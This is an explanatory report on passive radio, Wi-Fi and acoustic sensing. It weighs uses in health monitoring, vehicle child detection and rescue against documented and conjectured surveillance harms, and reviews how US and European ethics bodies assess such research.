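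Screening people for a disease is harder to justify than monitoring patients already diagnosed with it, because few of the people screened have the disease and most warnings would be wrong. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, a 2026 review, reports on a radio system that looked for Parkinson's in people's breathing during sleep. It flagged 86% of those with the disease and wrongly flagged 17% of those without it. Among 10,000 older people, 100 of them with Parkinson's, the system would correctly flag 86 and wrongly flag about 1,680, so only about 5% of its warnings would be right.

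### Children left in cars

An average of 37 children a year died of heatstroke in vehicles in the United States between 1998 and 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of NHTSA's Research on Unattended Child Reminder Systems (UCRS)* (2026), which summarises work by the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. Carmakers can respond with indirect systems, which infer that a child may be inside from events such as a rear door opening before the trip, or direct systems, which check for signs of life, often with radar.

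Transport Canada tested several technologies and found radar the most effective at detecting children, though none was perfect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke* (2026) reports that in NHTSA's tests, which used dummies simulating newborns, radar detection was inconsistent between vehicles and between seats in the same vehicle. Parents who rely on such a system therefore need to know how well it works in the seat where it performs worst.

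The indirect reminder is an important comparison because it does not sense people. Consumer Reports (2023) argued that it is especially inadequate for a child who climbs into a parked car, and that drivers may learn to ignore an alert that sounds so often. But GlobalAutoRegs' *Analysis of Cases in Japan* (2026) found that, of 14 fatal cases between 1984 and 2025, an indirect system might have given an alert in 13 and a direct one in only 5. The analysis counts alerts that a car could have issued, including any that a driver used to hearing them would have ignored, so it does not address alert fatigue.

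Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, rewards only direct sensing, while a draft UN regulation described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Children left in vehicles* (2026) would accept direct or indirect sensing. The share of Euro NCAP-rated cars with direct sensing rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*. The case for direct sensing is strongest for children who climb in unnoticed. For a forgotten child, the case depends on drivers paying more attention to a rarer and more specific alarm. That is plausible, and a carmaker could test it by recording how drivers respond.

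### Rescue and sound alerts

Searching rubble for survivors is probably the easiest use to justify, since the people underneath would almost certainly want someone to find them. The benefit still depends on what the sensor adds to alternatives such as search dogs and listening equipment. A useful field report would include the number of living people the sensor located that other methods had missed, and how often it led a team to dig where there was nobody. A false alarm takes time that another survivor may need. Tests with volunteers lying still under a prepared pile of concrete can show that a device works in principle, but not that it works amid the machinery, rescuers and moving debris around a collapsed building.

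Software that recognises a smoke alarm, a doorbell or a crying baby for deaf or hard-of-hearing people should be judged against flashing doorbells and vibrating alarms, which respond to one sound each and don't need to monitor all the sound in a room. The software is worth using if it covers more sounds or works in a hotel or a friend's house. Average accuracy would be a poor measure of its benefit, because missing one smoke alarm matters far more than missing ten doorbells. Deaf users should choose which sounds matter most, because hearing developers could easily guess wrong.

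### What each alternative asks of people

The usual argument against wearables is that they are inconvenient. Yun and colleagues point out that they depend on users to put them on correctly every day and keep them charged. In the autoimmune study, participants had to wear the wrist device around the clock, and the organisers telephoned those who often took it off.

The radio sensor needed no charging or buttons, but participants had to agree to sleep on one side of the bed, keep everyone else off that side and shut pets out of the bedroom. For the first two weeks they also wore an ankle sensor so that the researchers could tell which radio signals were theirs. A passive sensor may therefore still change how the whole household lives, and partners and pet owners in the home deserve a say.

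A call button gives its user the most control, because it reveals nothing until they press it. It fails when someone is unconscious or confused, or has left it on the bedside table. It is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring on a delirium ward, but a reasonable one for many people living independently. Cameras let staff see what happened. Kamo and colleagues could see that residents often fell while reaching for something, which suggests ways to prevent further falls. Staff who receive only a "fall detected" message have to work out the cause themselves.

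A sensor that records no images can still affect a patient's dignity. On the Basel ward, the radar produced nearly ten warnings per patient per day on average. A patient who can't get out of bed without someone checking may feel watched. Others may find the monitoring reassuring, or prefer it to having a stranger sit in the room.

The people being sensed should decide how to weigh these things where they can, but those most likely to be monitored are often least able to decide. In Basel, relatives consented for patients with delirium, who could not consent themselves. Kamo and colleagues required residents to consent for themselves and excluded those with severe dementia. A sponsor who claims that older or disabled people prefer radar should show that someone asked them, not only their families and carers, and should include the views of those who refused the system. The questions should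 be specific, such as who gets the alert and whether the system covers the bathroom. Some people would rather risk waiting longer on the floor after a fall than have a sensor in the bedroom, and they may have reasons other than a poor understanding of the technology.

### Whether leaving out pictures protects privacy

Developers often call radio sensing "privacy-preserving" because it takes no pictures, and there is a good case for this. Agrawal argues that radar and Wi-Fi can detect presence and motion without recording faces, clothing or speech, and that many people don't want cameras in private rooms. A leaked trace of radio reflections would also be far less humiliating than a leaked bathroom video. In practice, the choice may be between radar and no monitoring. Eichenbrenner and colleagues report that a camera-based bed alarm at another Swiss hospital drew objections from data-protection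 authorities and legal experts, and that France forbids such systems.

Todt and colleagues, the Karlsruhe researchers who identified people from Wi-Fi feedback, reject the privacy-preserving label. They accept that Wi-Fi sensing may have legitimate uses, but they "explicitly consider identity inference via WiFi sensing a privacy attack" because Wi-Fi is everywhere, works through walls and would probably be used to identify people without their explicit consent. They cite nine earlier papers that claim to preserve privacy, and list seven of them in their own table of systems that identify people.

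The objection applies to more than Wi-Fi, since *HOMER* notes that researchers have also identified people by gait from radar echoes. It is right about identification, and a paper that recognises individuals should not describe its method as privacy-preserving just because it uses no camera. But the objection does not show that every radar fall alarm is an attack on privacy. Agrawal compares what sensors record, while Todt and colleagues consider what someone could infer from the recordings. A bathroom radar that outputs only "fall" and deletes its signals at once is less intrusive than a camera, but one that stores its signals may not be, since somebody could reuse them for another purpose.

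A system can hold information about a known person even if it never tries to recognise anyone. Eichenbrenner and colleagues state that their radar processes no personal data, but for the study they took time-stamped warnings from the company's cloud and counted them for each patient. They could do this because the hospital knew who was in which bed. A record of when a particular patient gets up at night is private even without an image.

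Researchers also apply the label "privacy-preserving" to camera systems. Kamo and colleagues use it for a system that analyses residents' movements as stick figures, though for the study they filmed residents in their rooms day and night. A committee would learn more from knowing what the system infers, what it stores and who receives that information than from the label.

### How much a safety product needs to know

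Most of these benefits do not depend on knowing who anyone is.

| Use | What the system must detect | Must it know whose signal it is? | What it can give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alarm | A fall in a particular room | No | Identity, speech and a log of ordinary movement |
| Bed-exit warning | Someone leaving a particular bed | No, the bed is enough | Identity and tracking elsewhere |
| Child left in a car | Any sign of life | No | Identity and conversation |
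| Search under rubble | Any sign of life, and where | No | Almost everything else |
| Sound alerts | Sounds the user has chosen | No | Speech, speaker identity and stored audio |
| Sleep and breathing | One person's breathing | Yes, if others share the room | The person's name and recognition outside the bedroom |
| Parkinson's tracking | One person's walking over months | Yes, unless they live alone | Recognition of anybody else |

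Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) defines direct sensing as detecting a heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life, whether or not the system can also categorise or locate the person. But the protocol gives separate points for classifying the driver and front passenger by body size so the car can adapt its restraints. A carmaker that wants both sets of points may choose one sensor that can do much more than find a child.

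Home monitoring of a patient is the awkward case because the device has to tell the patient from other people in the home. The device in the Parkinson's study used machine learning to pick out the patient's reflections. This does not require recognising strangers, knowing the patient's name or sharing what the device has learned with other homes. Household rules can replace some of this capability. For example, if each person always sleeps on the same side of the bed, the side probably shows whose breathing the sensor is measuring, though keeping to that rule is less convenient.

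Removing a feature from the app achieves little if the company keeps the underlying signals. The bedroom sensors in the autoimmune study sent encrypted radio data to a server, and the Basel radar sent its data to the company's cloud for analysis. Agrawal describes consumer radars that process all data on the device and delete it immediately, an approach that would suit most alarms.

Deleting recordings makes a system harder to improve, because developers need recordings of failures to fix them. Kamo and colleagues' system detected 16 of 40 falls before its update and 23 of 34 afterwards, and the developers used failures observed in the first phase to guide the changes. Different residents took part in the two phases, so the update may not account for all of the improvement, but a rule that forbade all recording could still leave people with a worse alarm. Developers can keep recordings from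 a limited trial whose participants have agreed to it, and delete the signals in ordinary use.

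## Judging the surveillance risk and weighing it against the benefits

Warnings about passive sensing tend to mix documented use, demonstrated capability and conjecture. A use is documented when records or reporting confirm that somebody outside a laboratory has used a system on people, such as police using radar to find people behind walls. A capability is demonstrated when researchers have achieved it with volunteers or test equipment under published conditions, such as telling 161 people apart by Wi-Fi. Conjecture covers what someone might do, such as a state using café routers to pick out protesters. A reviewer should settle which of these a claimed harm is before weighing it.

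There is no publicly known, confirmed case of anyone using ordinary Wi-Fi signals to spy on a person. Jie Yang, a sensing researcher at Florida State University, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that such spying was probably already happening, but that he did not know of anyone doing it. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because such spying would leave almost no evidence for a victim to find. Still, a committee shouldn't treat Wi-Fi spying as an established practice.

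### Documented uses

The best-documented use is police radar. In January 2015, *New police radars can 'see' inside homes* (Heath, 2015) reported that at least 50 US law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and the US Marshals Service, had equipped officers with a handheld radar called the Range-R. They had begun doing so more than two years earlier and had told the courts and the public very little. The device works much like a builder's stud finder, except that it detects movement beyond the wall, including breathing, from up to 50 feet away (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015). *Without a warrant, police use radar device to peer inside homes* (Barajas, 2015) said the maker had sold nearly 200 of them at $6,000 each. The Marshals Service alone had spent at least $180,000 on the radars.

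A court case in Denver made one use of the radar public. Officers looking for a man who had violated the terms of his release used it to establish that someone was inside his house. According to ABA Journal's *Feds use radar that can detect movement in homes*, the appeals court upheld the arrest but expressed concern about the device.

Police Magazine's *Irrational Fear vs. Officer Safety* accused USA Today of "journalistic paranoia" and of presenting safety equipment as a spying tool. Officers about to force a door have good reason to want to know whether someone is behind it. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, counted 575 officers killed over the period it examined, 19 of them in situations such as hostage-takings and high-risk entries. But this argument applies only to the minutes before a justified entry. The Justice Department declined to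 explain how it used the radars, so outsiders could not tell whether officers also used them to decide which homes to enter.

The technology has since improved. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a newer radar, DePLife, and tested it with federal, state and local agencies over eight weeks. HSToday's *DHS S&T Delivers New Capability for Detecting Presence of Life* lists serving search warrants, looking for trafficked people and responding to hostage situations as possible uses. Jamison's *DHS S&T Delivers Detecting Presence of Life Technology to MaXentric* (2025) reports that the department handed the technology to its manufacturer in May 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that several city and county agencies have bought it, and the FBI has sought one too, according to its procurement notice *DEP Life System* (2025).

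Lincoln Laboratory is helping to make such radars tolerate small movements, including the vibration of a hovering drone. Earlier devices had to stay still or lean against the wall of the room. If this works, police may be able to check a home without an officer standing beside it, which would weaken a practical limit on how many homes they can check.

Through-wall imaging radar is also sold outside the United States. Camero-Tech, an Israeli manufacturer, has sold it to two police special forces in the Asia-Pacific region, according to EDR Magazine's *Two Asia-Pacific police special forces choose Camero-Tech’s XAVER™ 400 Systems* (2025).

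Vibration sensing is in use at borders. US Customs and Border Protection has had a fibre-optic intrusion-detection system since 2020, and defenceandsecurity.ca's *Sintela Awarded $35 Million Contract for Border Security Services by U.S. Government* (2025) describes a five-year contract to support it. The contract's ceiling has since risen to $200 million, according to Association of Pacific Ports' *New Member Profile*. Unnamed customers in the Middle East also use equipment from Sintela, the British maker, for border surveillance, according to its ADS Group *Company Profile*.

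The Intercept's *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities* (2025) describes a presentation in which the agency told vendors what it hoped to buy. It planned another 2,100 miles of fibre along the northern and southern borders. It also wanted its tactical unit, which the government sent to protests in Portland in 2020, to be able to "detect people within a structure or rubble." The presentation is good evidence of what the agency wants, but it doesn't show that the unit has such a device or has used one at a protest. A separate request for AI to track "suspicious activity" in dense residential areas didn't specify a sensor, so it isn't evidence about passive sensing.

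Jails in Kentucky use radar to monitor prisoners' heart rates and help prevent overdoses. That is a good reason to install the sensors, and nobody has reported a misuse. But prisoners can't leave, and guards could also use the heartbeat data to tell when a prisoner is agitated or asleep.

### What a misuser would gain

Most potential misusers already have cameras, phone data or both, so a reviewer needs to know what passive sensing would add. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, rejects the idea that existing surveillance makes a new method less risky, telling MIT Technology Review, "That way lies privacy nihilism." He is right that one intrusion does not excuse another, but the added harm still matters to the reviewer because it is what a restriction could prevent.

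Todt and colleagues give two reasons why an oppressive state might use Wi-Fi for surveillance. First, people are less likely to notice it. They associate routers with internet access and cameras with surveillance, so a protester who avoids a street with cameras may still walk past a café's Wi-Fi. The researchers call this an "inverse panopticon". The original panopticon was a prison design in which inmates behaved as if guards might be watching at any moment, whereas here people are watched while behaving as if they were not. Second, routers are already everywhere, and a state might take over badly secured ones that other people installed.

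A system that recognises people by their walk has a further advantage over phone tracking, because it can still identify protesters who leave their phones at home, as civil rights groups often advise.

Todt also conceded to Physics World that security services and criminals have much simpler ways of following people, such as footage from CCTV and video doorbells. His stealth argument is therefore strongest where cameras are rare, regulated or easy to avoid. The team's own tests weaken the argument about existing equipment, because a model trained at one receiving position mostly failed at the others. A state could save money on hardware but still need new recordings, at each café, of the people it wanted to recognise.

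Through-wall radar can show police whether someone is behind a particular wall now. A camera outside shows who went in, and a phone's location shows where the phone is, but neither reliably shows whether a person is there. The radar gives police the most new information in homes, where people have the strongest reason to expect that nobody is watching.

Internet providers could also supply police with a history of movement in a home. Comcast's motion feature shows customers live movement and a feed of recent activity. It reaches tens of millions of routers, according to Stan (2026) in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*. A customer who turns it on creates a timestamped record of movement in the household, as Radauskas (2026) points out in *Xfinity's new WiFi Motion feature turns your router into a police informant*. The terms on Xfinity's page allow Comcast to disclose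 this information to law enforcement and in any dispute to which Comcast is a party. No such disclosure has come to light.

Comcast's motion sensing is opt-in, according to *Comcast Adds Intrusive Motion Sensing to Wi-Fi Routers* (Guy, 2026), so the headline number of routers must greatly overstate how many homes it records. Other companies would gain less. Sensing firms hope to sell shops data on where customers walk, but shops can already learn much of that from cameras and phones.

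Abusive partners may be the people most likely to misuse the products now on sale, because doing so requires no research skill or new equipment. Someone who controls the household's internet account could turn on motion alerts and find out while at work that their partner is up and moving about. A tracker on the partner's phone would give more information outside the home, but the partner might leave the phone behind or find the tracker, whereas motion sensing in the router leaves nothing on the phone to find.

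Gillmor warns that presence detection could create another obstacle for people experiencing domestic abuse, and doubts that a stalker would follow a provider's terms of service. Comcast's terms have customers confirm that they are using the feature for lawful purposes, but an abuser can easily do so too. The feature has been shown to report movement, although Comcast doesn't guarantee its performance. No confirmed case of an abuser using it is public, so such use remains conjecture.

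Employers can already monitor staff through door passes, computer logs and cameras. Passive sensing would mainly let them also monitor rooms where a camera would be illegal or cause an outcry, such as toilets and break rooms. Gillmor suggests that companies could use it to monitor union organisers, but no confirmed case is known.

Palak Shah of the National Domestic Workers Alliance told MIT Technology Review that a presence record could help a nanny or cleaner who had not been paid for all her hours, but she expects that employers would usually end up using such tools against workers. Giving the worker her own copy of the record would help with unpaid hours but would not stop employers from using the record against her.

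A landlord who supplies a building's Wi-Fi might want to use it to learn when tenants are away or whether they have unauthorised lodgers, though both examples are conjecture. A smart lock or hallway camera can already show comings and goings, so Wi-Fi sensing would add information about what happens inside the flat. Ordinary Wi-Fi is bad at counting people who are close together, so detecting lodgers is less plausible than detecting an empty flat.

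A burglar could use sensing to check whether anyone is home, since Xiao and colleagues detected occupancy from outside a building. But ringing the doorbell or looking for a light or a car is easier. Neal Patwari, a pioneer of Wi-Fi sensing, made a similar point about spying on a house, telling MIT Technology Review that looking in through the window would probably work best. Sensing would help a burglar who wanted to check many homes without approaching any of them, but it seems unlikely to change what most burglars do.

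### How an industry reassurance has held up

Hetting (2021) reported in *Wi-Fi sensing*, an article on the trade site Wi-Fi NOW, that experts did not expect the technology to threaten privacy soon, or possibly ever. Taj Manku, chief executive of the sensing company Cognitive Systems, called linking a signal to an identifiable person "science fiction". He said the company's product could not tell exercise from walking around or determine who was moving. The analyst Dean Bubley found the criticism baffling, because motion sensors were already everywhere and cameras, microphones and phones offered easier ways to detect individuals.

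Manku's statement about identification was already wrong as a description of laboratory research. Todt and colleagues' survey includes a 100-person system from 2018 and a 50-person system from 2021 with a reported accuracy of 99.7%. A later result from Todt and colleagues makes the statement even harder to defend. The technology is also no longer limited to distinguishing exercise from walking, because Zhang and colleagues have since told different exercises apart.

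His description of the product may well have been accurate in 2021. No published test shows a home motion service recognising strangers, and the laboratory results came from controlled conditions. But a description of what a product does today doesn't limit what it will do later. Comcast added motion sensing to routers that customers already had, so a buyer could not have ruled it out by reading the box. A reviewer given such a reassurance should ask whether it describes the current software or a limit that an update can't remove.

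Manku also said the data was anonymised and contained no information about individuals. That is not true for a home with one occupant, such as Emily Nikolich's, where almost any movement the sensors registered was hers.

Bubley's argument has held up better, and Todt's concession supports it. Bubley's comparison with automatic doors is less convincing, because a door opener covers one doorway and can work without keeping a history. Cameras and phones are usually the greater threat, as the industry said, but the industry was wrong to treat identification by Wi-Fi as fantasy.

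### Street microphones with a second purpose

Gunshot detectors show how the purpose of a sensing system can change after a city installs it. Microphones above the street pick up loud bangs, software tries to separate shots from fireworks and other noises, and the system sends police a location. Flock Safety, an American police-technology company, sells one called Raven. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Flock was also advertising Raven alerts for human voices in distress. The advertisement showed police receiving an alert for screaming.

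The evidence that gunshot detection reduces violence is weak. Doucette and colleagues (2021) examined 68 large US metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect of ShotSpotter, the best-known system, on gun homicides or arrests. County figures could hide an improvement in the few neighbourhoods that have microphones. But Piza and colleagues (2023), who looked at the covered areas of Kansas City, also found no reduction in gun violence, although police collected more ballistic evidence. A city could reasonably value that benefit to investigators, even though it is separate from reducing shootings.

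Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 on about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts over 17 months. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them. ShotSpotter replied that the report did not call its accuracy into question, and put that accuracy at 97% based on customer feedback. Neither percentage gives the true rate of false alarms. The 9% figure can leave out real gunfire, because a person can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, and the absence of a casing doesn't prove that the alert was false. ShotSpotter's figure depends on police noticing and reporting mistakes, so a false alert may never be counted if officers find nothing and move on.

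The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to gunshot detectors, arguing that they place powerful microphones above crowded streets and that false alerts send police out expecting violence. ShotSpotter has said in its defence that its sensors detect bangs and do not monitor conversations. The Policing Project at New York University, which reviewed the system in 2019 at the company's request, judged the risk of voice surveillance to be extremely low. Yet prosecutors in California and Massachusetts have tried to use voices that gunshot detectors recorded as evidence.

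An assurance that a system ignores speech can't cover a distress detector, which has to analyse voices to recognise screams. The detector might still help a person under attack who can't reach a phone. A city would need to know how often the system mistakes children playing, an argument or a football crowd for an emergency, and what officers do when they arrive. To keep control, the city could write into its contract that any new type of detection needs a new public decision.

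### A method for weighing

Five questions cover most of what a reviewer needs to compare a surveillance risk with a benefit:

1. How severe is the worst realistic harm, and is it documented, demonstrated or conjectural?
2. How many people does the system expose, including bystanders?
3. Can those people notice the sensing and refuse it without giving up something important?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
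5. Would a less capable design keep the benefit?

Whether people are told about the sensing and can refuse it should be a separate question, because their bodies give off signals whether or not they agree. Sedenberg, Wong and Chuang (2017), in *A window into the soul*, point out that people can take off a wearable but can't easily control a heartbeat or an involuntary reflex. When portable cameras appeared in the 1880s, some resort beaches banned them until law and manners adapted. Such a ban depends on somebody seeing the camera, but Rodrigues observes that Wi-Fi sensing has no lens to cover and no obvious device to find.

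Reversibility is hard to judge because old recordings can later reveal things nobody expected when they were made. Sedenberg and colleagues cite research that linked the resting heart rates of more than 700,000 Swedish men, measured at 18 for military service, to their later risk of committing crimes. A teenager who agreed to a pulse measurement could hardly have foreseen that use. People can also change a leaked password much more easily than the way they walk. Deleting the signals at once prevents most of these problems, whereas a promise to use them responsibly depends on whoever holds them later.

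A reviewer should not turn the answers into scores and add them up, because the total would look precise but be based on guesses. The reviewer should start with the last question instead. If a simpler design keeps the benefit, the sponsor should adopt it, and the reviewer can then weigh only the remaining risk. Conjecture about a severe and permanent harm can justify an easy precaution, such as deleting signals, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a large benefit that trials have shown.

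The table applies the questions to a care home's radar that reports falls in bedrooms and bathrooms, and to a café that wants its Wi-Fi to recognise people.

| Question | Fall detector in a care home | Person recognition in a café |
|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic harm | A record of private habits, or discipline of staff based on the logs (conjecture) | A record of who visits and when, which an authority or a stalker could obtain (conjecture based on a demonstrated capability) |
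| People exposed | Residents, staff and visitors | Every customer, and perhaps people passing outside |
| Notice and refusal | The home can tell everyone, but some residents can't consent or move elsewhere | Customers see only a router, and refusing means staying away |
| Reversibility | Good if the device deletes its signals at once | Poor once somebody copies the recordings or the model |
| Less capable design | A fall alert with no identity and no movement history | A headcount, or a loyalty card for those who want one |

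The fall detector should usually pass if it works well enough in that home and staff can respond. Reasonable reviewers would still disagree about which records to keep. To check that help arrives quickly, the home needs to record when each alarm sounded and when someone came. But a manager could use those times to discipline a nurse who was busy with another resident. One reviewer might require the home to keep only monthly averages, while another might want individual times kept for a few weeks because an average could hide a resident who waited an hour on the floor. The staff should have a say in the choice.

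Reviewers might also disagree about residents with dementia who can't consent. A reviewer who gives most weight to physical safety would let relatives agree on a resident's behalf and watch for signs that the resident objects. One who gives more weight to privacy might allow a sensor in the bedroom but not in the bathroom, even though people fall there. Evidence about what residents with similar needs have chosen would help more than another accuracy figure.

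The café proposal should usually fail, because the benefit is small and a loyalty card provides it to people who choose to take part. Asking customers to opt in to recognition doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system would have to sense everyone who came in to work out who had agreed.

Reviewers would probably disagree about how much weight to give the Karlsruhe result. A sceptical reviewer could point out that the experiment was far from café conditions and that the café probably has a camera already, so a short trial with clear signs and no stored recordings might be acceptable. A more cautious reviewer would answer that later research may make recognition work in cafés, while the customers would have gained almost nothing in the meantime. A more realistic test could settle how well recognition works, but evidence that it works well would also strengthen the case against the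 café using it.

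## Ethics review before people are recorded

Researchers who want to test whether a café's Wi-Fi can sense its customers normally need an ethics committee's approval first. The committee's main job is to protect the people in the study. Depending on the country, the funder and sometimes the university, it may also consider passers-by or people on whom somebody might later use the method.

### How an American board decides

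In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The current text in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Many universities also apply it to their other research. It usually doesn't cover a router company testing motion alerts with its own money, or police using through-wall radar in a criminal investigation, even if the police learn something about the radar.

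The board then establishes whether the study involves human subjects. A person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with them, for instance by asking a volunteer to walk up and down a laboratory. A person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains or generates identifiable private information about them, even without contact. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. A living room clearly qualifies. A corridor is harder to classify, because people there expect others to see them but probably don't expect a router to record how they walk.

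Under the regulation, "intervention" includes manipulating someone's environment for research. A board could argue that a team using its own transmitter has manipulated the environment of everyone in range, while a team that only listens to existing Wi-Fi has not. The regulation gives no example involving radio, so boards could reasonably disagree.

Some studies with human subjects are exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers the observation of public behaviour, including visual or auditory recording. It applies if the researchers record nothing that readily identifies people, or if disclosure could not reasonably harm them legally, financially or professionally. Otherwise a board must at least check the privacy protections. Counting people in a public square might qualify, but sensing them at home would not. Another exemption covers brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to perform,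 but only if the researchers collect information through spoken or written answers or audiovisual recording. A trace of radio reflections isn't obviously any of these.

The exemption for secondary research may matter more, because it lets researchers reuse identifiable recordings without consent if the recordings are publicly available. Once a team posts labelled recordings of people walking, others can study them for purposes the participants were never told about, without full review by a board. The first board may be the only one that examines the data, so it has good reason to read the sharing plan closely.

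A study that isn't exempt needs the review board's approval. An experienced member can approve certain minimal-risk studies alone, but only the full board can reject a study. The board must find that the researchers have minimised risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that privacy protections are adequate where they are needed. It can demand changes, observe the consent process and suspend a study that breaks its conditions.

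Researchers normally get consent before recording anyone. The consent form must open with the main reasons someone might or might not want to take part. If the team collects identifiable private information, the form must also state whether researchers might remove the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research with people, argues in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that removing identifiers no longer guarantees anonymity. It wants consent forms to disclose the risk that people could still be recognised. A good form for a walking study would tell volunteers that someone might later use their recordings to recognise them elsewhere.

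A board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, the researchers must also show that they need it in that form. Where appropriate, they must inform people afterwards.

Research is minimal risk if it exposes people to no more risk than they ordinarily meet in daily life, so the standard gets weaker as surveillance spreads. The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) expects review boards to classify much AI research on existing data as minimal risk because data collection has become so common.

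### European practice

In the European Union, a sensing study that handles information about identifiable people must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever funds it, and satisfy any ethics committee that reviews it. The GDPR does not generally require an ethics committee's approval. That requirement comes from universities, funders, journals and national laws, which do not cover every study. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, report that European institutions often have no formal ethics review of research ideas and leave the decision to the researchers.

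Under the GDPR, a team needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or, at a public university, a task in the public interest. To use biometric data to identify someone uniquely, the team also needs explicit consent or another specific ground, such as a research provision in EU or national law that includes safeguards. If the work is likely to pose a high risk to people, the team must assess that risk before starting.

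European data protection authorities treat information from cameras, Wi-Fi tracking and other sensors as collected directly from the person, so the team should inform people when it records them. For passers-by, that usually means putting up signs, but walking past a sign is not explicit consent to biometric identification.

At Karlsruhe, Todt and colleagues paid participants €15 and told them they could withdraw at any time. Because the researchers recruited the people they recorded, they avoided most of the problem of recording bystanders.

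The GDPR also has a broader test of identifiability than the American definition, which depends on what the investigator can readily find out. The European test covers any means that the investigator or somebody else is reasonably likely to use, and singling a person out can be enough, even without a name. Todt and colleagues likewise define identification as linking recordings of the same person from different times. They compare it to recognising somebody on the bus to work every day without knowing who they are. An American board might call such recordings non-identifiable because the team has no names, while a European data protection officer would probably call them personal data.

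### Bystanders whose data may identify them later

Passers-by are not human subjects under the Common Rule if a team has no contact with them and their data count as non-identifiable. Research on de-identified data therefore needs no ethics review, consent or plan to reduce risks, according to the MRCT Center (2025), a US clinical-research policy group.

New methods can undermine this classification. Before the Karlsruhe study, a team could have recorded unencrypted Wi-Fi feedback from passers-by and truthfully told its board that nobody had published a way to recognise people from it. Once the study came out, that assurance would have been much weaker, even though the recordings had not changed. To recognise anyone, someone would still need other recordings of the same people for comparison, probably made from nearly the same position.

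To address this problem, the Common Rule requires federal departments to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and publish a list of techniques that produce identifiable information. In October 2022, SACHRP called the re-examination overdue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes the duty but does not mention anyone carrying it out.

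*The Changing Definition of Identifiable*, guidance from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, warns researchers that data outside the rule today may come under it later. By then, copies may be on many computers. Without waiting for the federal list, a committee can ask what would happen if somebody could recognise these passers-by in five years, and require the team to delete the recordings well before then.

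*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that boards identify and try to reduce risks to people who are not research subjects, particularly those who are exposed unknowingly and can't protect themselves. People near a hidden sensor fit this description. One of the committee's examples is recording technology in public spaces that picks up people outside the study.

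SACHRP's advice isn't binding, and it recommends that boards review such risks only when they are more than minimal. A board could follow the advice and still ignore passers-by if it thought Wi-Fi recording was no worse than the security camera already in the corridor.

### The clause on long-range effects

American review boards are mostly not responsible for considering how other people might misuse research. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. The clause gives effects on public policy as its example. There is a good argument for some such limit, since without one a board could block a study of prison sentences because its members disliked where the findings might lead. But the clause also seems to prevent a board from considering that a government might use a published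 identification method on protesters.

SACHRP illustrates the boundary with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The study might stigmatise their families directly, so the board should consider that risk. The findings might also lead the authorities to put such families under more surveillance, but the committee places this outside the board's remit because it depends on decisions that other people have yet to make.

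The clause still leaves a board more power over misuse than it may appear to, because it covers knowledge, not recordings. If labelled recordings of a volunteer's walk leak and somebody uses them to recognise her, the study has exposed one of its own subjects to harm. The board can therefore insist on secure storage, early deletion or restricted release. It would find it much harder to object to a paper reporting that people can be recognised by their walk.

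A board may also count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but it must disregard the long-range harm from applying that knowledge. SACHRP criticises this rule because the most important harms of AI research affect groups. A team could tell the board that its method would help to find missing people, but the board would have to disregard the possibility of a state using it to find dissidents.

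A university can avoid part of this problem without asking its board to break the rule. Its officials can't approve a study that the board has refused, but they may refuse one that it has approved, so they could have a separate panel consider misuse.

### Bodies that do consider misuse

Germany has a broad system of this kind. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee on security-relevant research, and many universities have local committees. The local committees consider whether others could directly misuse knowledge or technology to cause serious harm, including harm to people's freedom. They take cases from any discipline, so they could discuss Wi-Fi identification. They mainly advise, and a researcher can usually go ahead against their advice unless the university or funder intervenes. The number of committees and cases gives some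 indication of activity, but not of how many projects changed or whether any misuse was prevented.

The European Union examines projects before it funds them. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure under the previous funding programme. Applicants completed a checklist of ethics issues, and at least two independent experts screened the proposals that needed it. Serious or complex cases went to a fuller assessment. In the current programme, Horizon Europe, applicants answer a question about potential misuse as part of a security check. The European Commission's guidance on misuse mentions surveillance technologies that could curtail human rights and civil liberties.

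The Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement, such as requiring an independent adviser or limiting who receives certain results. This gives it more power than an advisory committee, but only over projects it funds. Outside experts can also catch what an applicant leaves off the checklist. It is not known how often this check has reduced misuse.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is also tied to funding, as applicants to a major AI grant programme at the university cannot receive their money until they complete the review (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). A panel works with them to identify harm their project could do to society and ways to reduce it. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

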